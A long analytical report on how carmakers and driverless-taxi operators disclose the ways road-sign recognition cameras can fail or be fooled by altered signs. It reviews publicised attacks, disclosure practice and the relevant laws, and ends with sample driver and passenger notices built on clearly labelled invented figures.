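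Drivers can easily miss these warnings. The advice about stop signs is one of 13 warnings on its page, and many owners never consult the manual. The long lists also resemble the Toronto video that covered 41 situations, which taught drivers no more than a video covering two.

A short list can be worse, though. Mazda's *How to Use the Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)*, for the 2026 CX-5, lists only five conditions in which the system may go wrong. Four concern the map or the car's position on it. The fifth is that the camera does not detect signs correctly, and drivers have to look up the camera's own section to find out why that happens.

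Toyota tells owners that it does not indicate a malfunction if the car misses or misreads a sign. This is reasonable if it means no part has broken. But an owner who reads it has little reason to report the error, and reports of unexplained errors are one of the few ways a carmaker could discover an attack.

Some of the missing numbers must exist, because European law requires a road test of speed assistants. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and software to many carmakers, announced that six independent laboratories in five European countries had confirmed that its software meets or exceeds the EU standards. A buyer can conclude that the displayed limit was right for at least 90% of the test distance, but can't tell whether the figure was 91% or 99%. If the owner's roads resemble those in the test, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would show the wrong limit for 1,080 miles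 at 91% and for 120 miles at 99%.

### What taxi passengers can find out

A list of 30 causes would not help a passenger in a driverless taxi, who cannot take the wheel. The taxi companies mainly answer questions about safety by comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers. This tells passengers how often the cars crash, but they can find out much less about why. Car owners can find out what may go wrong, but not how often. Waymo's recall reports on flooded lanes and school buses are more specific than anything in the manuals, but Waymo writes them for a regulator and few passengers are likely to read them.

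A crash rate also can't show whether a company has tested its cars against altered signs. Some engineers worry about such attacks. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of people who work on automated driving, about 19% of follow-up responses emphasised adversarial attacks. The paper reports 73.68%, but that is the share among only the 26.03% of responses that raised attacks of any kind. One participant thought security might not get enough attention until there was an accident.

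Readers can also mistake a company's network and data security for protection against attacks on its vision system. Mobileye's security page lists audits, industry labels for data protection and regular reviews by outside specialists. These checks cover the company's networks and the information it holds, so they are not evidence about whether someone can fool its cameras.

### Tesla's replies to Keen Lab in 2019

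When researchers demonstrate an attack in public, the company has to respond to a specific finding. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) is unusual because it includes Tesla's replies below the lab's results. The lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, had used a misleading image to start a Tesla's wipers, altered the road surface to lead a car into the oncoming lane, and broken into a car's software to steer it with a games controller.

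Tesla replied that the wiper test used a television directly in front of the windscreen, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", and that drivers could always choose the manual wiper setting. That is a fair answer, because wipers that start on a dry day do little harm.

Tesla said the lane test result was "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot", and added that drivers should always be prepared to do so. Both statements about the driver are accurate, but they don't support the conclusion, because the car can still be misled and the driver may not correct it in time. Some drivers in Singer and Jenness's road study needed more than five seconds to take the wheel, and a car at 60 mph travels about 134 metres in five seconds. The argument also fails for the taxis that Tesla now runs without drivers.

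Tesla responded to the games controller test by pointing to security updates in 2017 and 2018, and wrote that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected". It could name a repair for a conventional software flaw, but it described none in its reply on the lane test. The claim about customers is reassuring only if Tesla would have recognised an affected customer, and Tesla did not explain in its reply how it had checked for them.

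Tesla also told the researchers that their report did not qualify for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. It praised their effort and skill in the same message, and the South China Morning Post quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, calling the research "solid work". If bounties don't cover attacks that deceive a camera, researchers have less reason to report them to the company first.

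### Mobileye's reply to McAfee in 2020

The security company McAfee reported that a small change to a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph. In one mode, the cruise control then began to accelerate the car, and the test driver braked. McAfee told Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, then published on 19 February 2020, well beyond the 90 days in its policy. Both companies were grateful but expressed no plans to fix the cars already on the road. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported that Tesla did not answer requests for comment.

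Mobileye first argued that stickers on signs "can confuse a human eye", and told Gizmodo that it therefore did "not consider this an adversarial attack". But intent is what makes an alteration an attack, and one that also fools people would be more dangerous. It is also doubtful that the stickers would confuse people. McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. A test of how people read the sign would have settled the matter, but neither company cited one. Even a person who misread it might have doubted an 85 mph limit on an ordinary road.

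Mobileye also argued that the system "was designed to support human drivers—not autonomous driving", and that future driverless cars would also use other data, such as maps. This is true and relevant, since a map could expose an impossible speed limit. But data in future cars doesn't help the owner of a 2016 car, whose cruise control could use the camera's reading.

The reply also left out how many cars had the older camera. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable and that the same chip could be in up to 5.7 million vehicles, including some Audis, Mazdas and Nissans. He got the larger figure by subtracting the 3 million vehicles that had Mobileye equipment in 2014 from 8.7 million chips four years later. McAfee said Mobileye's cameras were in over 40 million vehicles by 2020, so the 8.7 million may not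 have been a running total and the estimate could be far too low. Nobody appeared to have tested the other brands. Mobileye was in the best position to say how many cars had the older camera and whether the other brands used it in the same way.

McAfee described its work more cautiously than many of the headlines did. It called the work highly academic, and its head of threat research, Steve Povolny, thought it "quite improbable" that attackers would try this before cars were truly autonomous. It also found that a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera resisted the same change, though it called that testing very limited.

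### How coordinated disclosure works

The waiting period in coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to check the finding and prepare a fix, and the deadline prevents the maker from delaying forever. This arrangement suits a flaw in one program that one company can repair with an update.

Reporting a flaw to one company works badly for attacks on vision systems, because many products share the weakness. In March 2020, CERT/CC, an American centre that normally passes reports between researchers and companies, published a note that treats the weakness as a flaw in all neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual technique of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. Anyone who can influence such a network's input can, with enough effort, make it give a wrong answer. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. Its main recommendation, training the network on attack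 examples, makes attacks harder but does not guarantee protection.

Because the advisory was generic, CERT/CC notified and listed no vendors. It also observed that companies seldom disclose which algorithms they use, so a reader can't work out which products are affected. The note has a severity score of 0, and the fields that should explain the score are blank. The 0 means that nobody scored the problem, but a hurried reader could take it to mean "harmless."

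Researchers sometimes cannot say which products an attack affects. The team behind *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested only publicly available networks, then sent its findings and a proposed defence to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi because those companies' systems work in a similar way. Only the companies can find out whether the attack works on their products, and the disclosure does not require them to tell anyone.

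There seems to be no published count of how many carmakers answer such reports. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a study of how German companies handle disclosure, shows how hard it is to collect one. Its mailed letters produced one completed questionnaire. A reminder in a second survey brought replies from 11 companies, seven of which declined to take part. The low response is weak evidence that the companies ignore researchers, since many security teams reserve their contact address for reports of actual vulnerabilities.

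*RollBack* (2022), about an attack on wireless car keys, praises the chipmaker NXP for taking disclosure very seriously. But it suggests that carmakers might not find the attack alarming, because a thief has to repeat it from scratch for each car and could break a window instead. That reasoning would not apply to an altered road sign, which could affect every vulnerable car that passes it.

### The agreement not to name the cars

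Wang and colleagues published a list of five car models and said they had tested four of them. They did not say which four, or which car had the stop-sign weakness, partly because they had agreed with the companies not to. They describe this as the least anonymity that would still protect the companies, since only one model on the list was not tested.

Owners still know almost nothing about which of the five models is vulnerable. An owner of one of them, with no other information, has a one-in-five chance of having the vulnerable one. Buyers cannot credit the makers of the three cars that resisted every attack, and the maker of the fifth model is under suspicion although the researchers never tested its car.

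The main argument for naming the product is that people can use the information. Owners can stop relying on a vulnerable stop-sign display that day, and used-car buyers can ask whether the previous owner installed the update. Naming the product also puts pressure on the manufacturer, which loses no sales over a slow repair if only it and the researchers know which car is vulnerable.

Opponents of naming the car worry first about attackers. The name would help someone who wanted to harm a particular person and knew what that person drove. It would help someone who alters a sign much less, because they can't choose which cars pass it. Secrecy is also not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker, since Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented their cars and others could do the same. Publishing the attack method would help attackers far more than naming the car.

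The concern about alarming people who can do nothing is more reasonable for driverless taxis, whose passengers can only choose not to ride, than for cars with a driver. Yet the 2017 pacemaker notice gave patients the model names, though they had far less control than a supervising driver has.

A better objection is that naming products can be unfair to manufacturers. A test covers one software version, but the name stays in search results long after an update. Publicity also falls on whichever brand the researchers happened to test. In 2020 the headlines were about Tesla, although Mobileye had made the camera and other brands used the same chip. Similarly, the vulnerable part described in *RollBack* was probably a receiver that several carmakers could have bought from the same supplier. Companies that expect to be embarrassed may also stop cooperating with researchers, who would then publish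 without giving them time to prepare a fix.

These objections support careful naming, with the component, software version and test date, more than permanent secrecy. Anonymity makes sense while a company is preparing a repair, but it should end when the repair is available or a fixed period has passed, whichever comes first.

### Who could receive what

Much of the dispute comes from treating disclosure as a single decision, when different people need different facts. The table shows one way to divide those facts among them once researchers have confirmed a weakness in a product.

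| Information | Users | Regulators | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected model, function and software version | When a fix is ready or the period ends | At once | When users learn it |
| What to do in the meantime | At once, for every car with the function | At once | At once |
| Test results | A short summary with the conditions | Everything, including failed runs | Totals for every attack, car and sign |
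| Details needed to repeat the attack | No | In confidence | In confidence, to check a fix or build a defence |
| Suspected attacks on the road | The number, and how the company looks for them | Each case, with camera images | Cases without personal data |
| Number of vehicles affected | With the model name | At once | With the model name |

The advice in the second row has to go to all owners, because a private message to owners of one model would reach the press within a day. It therefore cannot be very specific. "Read the signs yourself, because the display can be wrong" is suitable, but "ignore the stop-sign display" would lead owners of unaffected cars to stop using a useful feature.

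Regulators need results from failed test runs as well as successful ones so that a company can't choose a flattering average. They are also the only outsiders who could compare confidential reports from several makers and notice that the same camera caused the problems in all of them.

The waiting period before publication is useful only if someone is working on a repair. By the time McAfee published, neither company had expressed plans to fix the older cars, so waiting longer would have protected the companies and left owners with a vulnerable camera. When a maker decides not to repair a product, its owners should hear about the weakness and the decision immediately.

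## What does the law require companies to disclose?

No rule in the EU, the UK, the US or China appears to explicitly require a manufacturer to tell owners when it decides not to fix a car camera that altered road signs can fool. Most of the laws that come close either forbid companies to exaggerate what a car can do or require them to report to a regulator.

To compare the rules, suppose a published study finds that altered signs fooled a named car model's road-sign recognition every time the car passed them. The carmaker accepts the result, and no crash has followed. Does the carmaker have to tell the owners?

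### The EU's AI Act and the exception for cars

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring companies to disclose rare errors and adversarial attacks. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in products that need an outside conformity check. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, these systems must come with instructions stating their expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions must also cover "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on those levels, and any that may endanger health or safety. Article 13 sets no minimum probability, so a maker could not omit a known circumstance merely because it was rare.

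The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their output, but not to defeat every attack. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

Together, the two articles would probably require the instructions to mention the weakness in the test case, because the maker knows of a circumstance that lowers the system's robustness. But Article 13 is written for "deployers", and the Act's definition of that word excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The definition therefore covers a taxi company but not a family driving its own car, although the family would probably receive the same instructions. Article 13 also doesn't require makers to write to existing owners when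 a new weakness is discovered.

Cars fall outside both articles. The Act largely leaves products that already have their own approval systems to those systems. Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the laws concerned, including the EU's rules for approving vehicles. Under these rules, an authority checks each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The only parts of the Act that apply to AI in such vehicles are the rule on classifying systems as high-risk, an article on real-world testing and the closing articles.

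The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded this exception but kept it. It also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 15 therefore bind no company, and even in 2028 they will not bind carmakers directly.

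The high-risk requirements may reach carmakers indirectly. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission must take them "into account" when it writes certain new rules for vehicles. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. A legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expects future vehicle rules to integrate the requirements progressively, but the amending law says only that they will do so "in due course", without giving a date. The same law moved machinery, such as factory robots with cameras, onto the list with cars. Machinery does have a firm deadline, and the Commission's matching rules for it should apply by 2 August 2028.

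Even the indirect route may not cover ordinary road-sign recognition. Article 109 amends a provision on automated vehicles, not cars with a supervising driver, although a parallel article covers the general law on vehicle approval. Both apply only to safety components. The 2026 law defines these as parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or parts whose failure endangers them, and its preamble excludes functions that only assist the user or add convenience. A maker could argue that a sign display only adds convenience, but that argument would be much weaker for a car that brakes for stop signs, because a failure could cause a crash.

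Older EU laws fill some of the gap. A carmaker must inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle on the market presents a serious risk. Under consumer law, a seller may not leave out material information that an average buyer needs for an informed decision. A court might find it material that a stop-sign function fails every time, but this rule does little for someone who bought the car two years before the test, because it protects people who are deciding whether to buy.

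### UN rules on cybersecurity

The EU and the UK approve vehicles under technical regulations negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The US and China are not parties to the agreement behind these regulations. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cyber risks before it can get a vehicle type approved. The regulation applies to all new vehicles in the EU from 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, lists passenger cars, goods vehicles and trailers with electronic control units among the vehicles covered on its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

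A vehicle maker must report to the approval authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, according to The Art of Service's compliance summary, *UNECE WP.29 R155*. Whether an altered sign counts as a cyberattack is debatable. The regulation covers threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, and a sticker on a sign does not touch them. But an authority could argue that the camera is an electronic component and that the sticker makes it malfunction.

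If the authority is right, the maker in the test case would have to include the weakness in its next report, which could be up to a year away. If the maker is right, it would not have to report the weakness at all. Owners have no right to be told about the weakness under either interpretation.

### UN rules on driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect on 22 September 2024 and covers systems that steer and control speed continuously under a driver's supervision. In addition to the manual, the maker must provide free information that a non-technical reader can understand, covering the driver's responsibilities, the system's capabilities and limitations, and how the car behaves at and beyond its "system boundaries". The maker must not mislead customers about these limits or the level of automation.

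System boundaries include conditions that affect the system's ability to work as intended. An altered sign fits that description as well as fog does, so a cautious maker might include altered signs in its information for drivers. But the maker sets the boundaries, and the regulation does not mention published tests. If the system cannot detect a declared boundary, the maker has to document this and persuade the approval authority that it does not make the system unsafe. Altered signs would usually be a boundary the system cannot detect, since a system that could recognise them could ignore them. The detailed explanation would then go to the authority, not the driver.

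The rules on speed limits give drivers a more direct reason to know about false signs. A system under Regulation 171 must "aim to" determine the speed limit and must display its result continuously. According to the regulation's introduction, "aim to" marks requirements a system may not always be able to meet, so misreading one sign is not in itself a breach. If the new limit is lower than the car's current maximum speed, the car must adopt it automatically. A sound or vibration alerts the driver, unless the driver has permanently switched off that alert.

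A false 5 km/h sign like the one Ma and colleagues used could therefore slow a car that fully complies with the regulation. The maker may let drivers accept or reject each speed change before it happens, which would protect an attentive driver from a false sign, but the regulation does not require this.

A maker must notify the authority as soon as practical when it learns of a collision in which someone needed medical help or an airbag deployed, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. It must also report every year on the distance driven, the number of such collisions and how often the system switched itself off. Makers do not have to report misread signs. The test case would not trigger a notification, and no report would go to the public.

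These details come from the original version of the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a supplement in force since 12 June 2025, and the United Nations (2025) has notified governments of further amendments. A maker would need to check which version applied when its model was approved.

The regulation's introduction acknowledges that neither the rules nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this information.

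### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves in Great Britain. The government has aimed to have it fully working in the second half of 2027, so most of its duties have yet to take effect. The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to judge the vehicles. The principles must be designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

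That standard applies to a vehicle's overall driving, so a car could be safer than a careful driver on average and still misread one kind of altered sign. The statement guides officials and does not oblige a company to describe particular weaknesses to passengers. Companies that run authorised vehicles will have to give the government safety information, and the Act makes withholding it or giving false information an offence. Ministers must also monitor how the vehicles perform and publish reports. Passengers could learn of a weakness from these reports, but only if the government chose to include it.

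The Act's marketing offences also protect people who buy ordinary cars with driver assistance. One lets the government reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles. Another covers commercial communications likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely without supervision. A maker could therefore commit an offence by calling its driver assistance "self-driving", but not by accurately describing it as assistance without mentioning the published test.

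### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless systems. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, compared with five seconds in the UN regulation. Under a 2025 revision, companies generally have five days to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell what the car detected. The order would not require a report in the test case, because no crash has occurred.

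Recall law is the only American regime under which owners regularly receive a letter. A maker that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, even if the defect has not injured anyone, and must notify owners, normally within 60 days of that report. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it. The company knew of no real attack, so a published demonstration can lead to a recall.

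The Jeep's weakness is easier to call a defect because Miller and Valasek got into the car's own computer systems. A maker could argue that a camera fooled by an altered sign is working as designed, but in conditions it was never built for. NHTSA has some room to disagree. In a 2016 enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, the agency said that when nobody had yet exploited a weakness, it would consider how likely an attack was, including the expertise, equipment and time required. These factors resemble the effort ratings that car security engineers use, and they have the same shortcomings.

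NHTSA might not insist on a recall, since it closed the phantom-braking case without one despite thousands of reported incidents. A test with no incidents on public roads would give it less evidence than it had in that case. But consistently failing to detect stop signs is more dangerous than braking briefly, and could justify a recall even without such incidents.

Bills in Congress would, if passed, change the rules mainly for more automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, which House members introduced in 2026, relies on a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe. The Stay in Your Lane Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make companies define the conditions in which their systems can operate safely and keep them within those conditions. Both bills might force manufacturers to examine the effects of altered road signs, but neither focuses on telling owners what tests have found.

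### California's rules and the Tesla case

California requires more disclosure to car buyers than the federal government does. Since 2023, a dealer or maker delivering a new car with partial automation has had to give the buyer a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limitations. The same duty applies when an update adds such a feature. The duty does not depend on a crash, but it applies when the customer receives the feature, so owners who already had the car when the researchers published would not get a new notice. The maker also has considerable freedom to choose which limitations to describe.

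The same law forbids names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think that a partly automated car is autonomous. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed complaints against Tesla under earlier rules on misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to claims that the system could make trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla had warned that drivers must supervise, but the DMV argued that these disclaimers contradicted the names and did not stop them from being misleading.

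An administrative judge agreed that Tesla's marketing was misleading and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had complied, partly by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state, and did not suspend the company. Tesla went to court to overturn the finding.

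The case shows that a regulator can act on an overall impression even when the small print is accurate, which fits what Singer and Jenness found about names. But it took more than three years and concerned exaggeration. A company could respond by changing a name without disclosing any known way to deceive its cameras.

California requires driverless car companies to report collisions to the DMV within 10 days, and the DMV publishes the reports. Companies applying to run a driverless service have also had to certify that their vehicles can detect and respond to cyberattacks. The public can't learn from this certification how a car performed against altered signs.

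### The duty to warn and the Benavides verdict

American product liability law works through lawsuits after an injury, and its details vary by state. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely cited summary, treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. Companies do not have to warn of every conceivable danger.

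The *Restatement* also describes a duty to warn after the sale, which not every state accepts. It depends on whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- the seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it
- the seller can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them

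In the test case, the maker can find owners through its own records and email them at little cost, and drivers can act on the warning by reading the signs themselves. The parties would dispute whether the risk is substantial. That depends partly on how often drivers will encounter altered signs, which nobody can estimate well. An injured person would also have to prove that an altered sign caused the crash and that a warning would have prevented it. Investigators would struggle to establish the cause, and the company could dispute the effect of a warning by citing experiments in which drivers soon relaxed.

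Such a claim succeeded in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025. In 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran a stop sign and a flashing red light in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

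The jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately. It held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

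Tesla's manual already told drivers to pay attention, so a general instruction does not guarantee protection in court. But the jury did not have to say what warning would have been adequate, and it also considered the car's design. The verdict does not bind other juries, and the case did not involve an attacker. It is good evidence that a company can pay large damages for how it presents driver assistance, but not that a court would require the company to mention altered signs.

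The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its instructions and any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. Like American law, it lets injured people claim compensation but does not require companies to publish anything beforehand.

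### China's limits on advertising

China tightened its rules in 2025. In February its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and software updates for connected cars. Pressure for tighter rules grew in March after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance shortly before impact. In April the ministry told about 60 companies not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". It also told them to define the limits of their systems, avoid exaggeration and strictly fulfil their duty to inform users.

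That duty to inform could cover conditions in which a car misreads signs. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention altered signs, so it is unclear whether the maker in the test case would have to give more than a general description of the system's limits.

Owners are more likely to learn of such weaknesses through a recall. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7 cars because their motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle extreme situations, and fixed the problem with a software update. The public notice described a weakness in perception and response, much as a notice about altered road signs would have to, but it followed a fatal crash.

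### Duties not to overstate and duties to speak

A ban on exaggeration limits what a company can say, while a duty to speak requires it to disclose information. The difference matters most for unlikely risks. A company that never mentions altered signs has made no false claim about them, unless it advertises that its cameras can't be fooled or can read whatever a human can. A ban on exaggeration could apply to claims like Volvo's comparison of its camera with the human eye.

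| Rule | Who receives the information | Applies from | Must the maker in the test case tell owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Deployers | August 2028 for AI in products | No, because cars fall outside |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval authority | July 2024 for new EU vehicles | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Drivers for limits, authority for crashes | September 2024 | Not clearly |
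| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Government | Planned for 2027 | No |
| NHTSA's crash order | NHTSA, then the public in part | 2021 | No, because there was no crash |
| US recall law | NHTSA and owners | Already in force | Only if the weakness is a safety defect |
| California's notice for buyers | Buyers | 2023 | No, if they already own the car |
| US duty to warn | Users | Already in force, varies by state | Possibly |
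| China's 2025 notice | Users and regulators | 2025 | Not clearly |

Recall law and the duty to warn come closest to requiring disclosure, but both leave the first decision to the manufacturer, which judges whether the weakness is a defect, or whether the risk is substantial, before any regulator or court does. In a doubtful case the company can wait, and if no crash follows, it may never have to defend that choice.

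Liability also affects how companies warn. A lawyer preparing for a trial will want the manual to list every known cause of error, since a plaintiff can point to any that is missing. Adding "altered signs" as the thirty-first cause might help the company in court, but the Toronto experiments suggest it would help drivers much less.

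## What would an accurate notice say, and how should it be tested?

A notice for drivers can be much shorter than the lists in the manuals, and more useful. The example below uses invented figures for a fictional car, the Marlow 2, which shows speed limits and stop signs on its dashboard but does not brake for them.

### A notice for a driver

> **Illustration only: invented car, invented figures**
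>
> **Marlow 2 sign display: read the road signs yourself**
>
> The display helps you notice speed limits and stop signs. It can be wrong, so if it disagrees with a sign on the road, obey the sign.
>
> It may miss a sign, show the wrong limit or show a sign that is not there, and a wrong sign may stay on the screen. It is wrong most often in darkness, low sun, rain and fog, and it may not warn you.
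>
> In 2026 we drove 100,000 ten-mile test trips with software 4.2. In clear daylight, the display was wrong on about 10 in 10,000 trips (range 8 to 12). In darkness, low sun, rain or fog, it was wrong on about 110 in 10,000 (range 96 to 126). If you make 1,000 trips a year, 200 of them in those conditions, expect about three with a wrong display.
>
> People can also alter signs to deceive cameras. Our display was right on all 60 test drives past altered signs, but other alterations might work. We know of no case on a public road, but we could mistake one for an ordinary error. We cannot say how likely it is.
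>
> To report a wrong display, park and press "Report". The car will send us the camera images.
>
> Updated 1 December 2026

Each part of the notice rests on evidence from earlier sections.

| What the notice tells the driver | Reason |
|---|---|
| Read the signs yourself | The rule works whatever the cause, and Toronto drivers taught about responsibility glanced away less than those taught a list of limits |
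| What the display helps with | A speed warning protects only drivers who leave it on |
| The three kinds of error, and that a wrong sign may stay | Three of four cars in road tests remembered signs, so a sign that stays on the screen may still be false |
| The worst conditions, and that the car may not warn | In nine Tesla crashes, the system missed its own poor visibility or alerted the driver too late |
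| Separate rates, with the software version | One average would hide an elevenfold difference |
| "10 in 10,000" instead of "rare" | Readers of "rare" overestimate a risk far more than readers of a number |
| The ranges | In experiments, numerical ranges cost the source little trust |
| About three trips a year | People underestimate risks that build up through repetition |
| All 60 drives, but other alterations might work | Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence about new ones |
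| No known case, and why that proves little | The FDA recommends explaining limited detection |
| No figure for the chance of tampering | Nobody knows how often drivers meet altered signs |
| How to report | Owners' reports are one of the few ways to discover an attack |
| The date | An update can remove a weakness or add one |

The notice also has to put these points in a sensible order. *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates* (Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor, 2015) describes experiments in which people sorted sentences about medicines. Most put the medicine's purpose first and the directions for use next, and in one experiment the possible problems came last. American medication guides open with the main dangers, which the researchers think lacks balance. The FDA, however, wants risks and actions near the top of a security notice. The Marlow notice meets both demands by opening with what the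 display does and what to do when it is wrong, then giving the details.

The notice for a car that acts on signs would need one more sentence near the top to warn the driver that the car may slow down for a sign that is not there.

### Two bad notices made of true sentences

The next two notices describe the same car. Every sentence in them is consistent with the test results above.

> **Illustration: a version that alarms**
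>
> **Could someone deceive your car?**
>
> People can alter road signs to deceive cameras like the one in your car. Researchers made false signs appear in two cars from leading brands on 97% of test drives. New alterations might work on your car too, and you might never find out. We cannot say how likely this is. Marlow 2 cars will also show a wrong sign on about 600,000 trips this year. Please stay alert.

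> **Illustration: a version that misleads**
>
> **Tested over a million miles**
>
> We tested the Marlow 2's sign display over a million miles of driving. In clear daylight, it was right on 99.9% of trips. Its camera never gets tired and never looks at a phone. The display showed the right sign on every test drive past signs we had altered on purpose, and we know of no case of anyone fooling it on the road. Errors are uncommon. The manual describes the system's limits.

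The alarming version opens with the danger that has the least evidence and leaves ordinary errors until the end. The 97% comes from other companies' cars and applies only to a driver who meets that particular false sign. The notice omits the result for this car, which was 60 correct displays out of 60. The 600,000 trips are just the driver's three trips a year multiplied by 200,000 owners. *Patient information leaflets* describes focus groups in which fear was the most frequent reaction to leaflets for common medicines, and those leaflets at least told people how to use the product. "Please stay alert" doesn't tell drivers what to do when the display doesn't match the road.

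The misleading version mainly leaves things out. It gives the rate for clear daylight and omits the other one. Even the omitted rate would look harmless as a percentage of successes, because 98.9% seems close to 99.9% although the error rate is 11 times higher. "Every test drive" hides that there were only 60, so the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Three errors in 1,000 trips do count as "uncommon" on the European scale for side effects, but few readers know that scale. The remark about tiredness is true of any camera, so it doesn't show how well this one reads signs.

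Neither version tells drivers to read the signs themselves. Adding that instruction to the top of either one would probably do more good than correcting any of the figures.

### A passenger who cannot take the wheel

A passenger in a driverless taxi needs a different notice, and needs it before booking.

> **This example uses an invented company and invented figures.**
>
> **Before you book a driverless taxi**
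>
> You do not need to watch the road, and you cannot take over the driving.
>
> On 10 million trips in this city, our taxis had 40 crashes that injured someone. We estimate that human drivers would have had about 60 on the same trips.
>
> Our taxis can misread signs, closed lanes and police hand signals. People could also deceive their cameras. We know of no such case, but we might not recognise one, and we cannot say how likely it is. The 40 crashes include every crash that injured someone, whatever the cause.
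>
> You can end a ride early by pressing "Pull over" and report a problem by pressing "Help".

The notice starts with the passenger's role because people find it hard to understand. In the German experiment with dashboard displays, Czupi and Shi found relatively low understanding of the driverless system, even among people who had read that they could fully disengage from traffic.

The crash comparison is the most important part of this notice because the passenger is deciding whether to ride. Forty crashes are compatible with a true rate of about 29 to 54 per 10 million trips, so the taxis crash less often than human drivers if the estimate of 60 for humans is sound. A company without enough miles for such a comparison should replace it with "We do not yet know whether our taxis are safer than human drivers." The count covers only past trips, and attacks could become more common. The evidence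 for this notice is weaker than the evidence for the driver's notice because most of the training experiments involved people who could take the wheel.

### The day after a demonstration

Suppose that a video of a car displaying a false stop sign is on every news site, and the maker of the Marlow 2 has not yet tested its own car. It could publish this:

> **Example notice for an invented car and event**
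>
> **Yesterday's report about false stop signs** (3 March, 8 a.m.; next update by 10 March)
>
> Researchers have shown that some cars can display a stop sign that is not there. We do not yet know whether the Marlow 2 has this weakness, and we are testing it now. You can keep using the sign display, which does not control the brakes, but read the road signs yourself. If the display shows a sign that you cannot see, do not brake suddenly. Check the road and follow the signs that are there. We know of no case on a public road, but we might not recognise one. To report a wrong display, park and press "Report".

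The FDA recommends communicating as early as possible and preparing templates, because a company that starts writing after the news breaks will lose time. It also recommends updating a notice as the facts change. Promising a date for the next update stops owners from reading silence as good news, but the company has to publish on that date even if the tests are unfinished.

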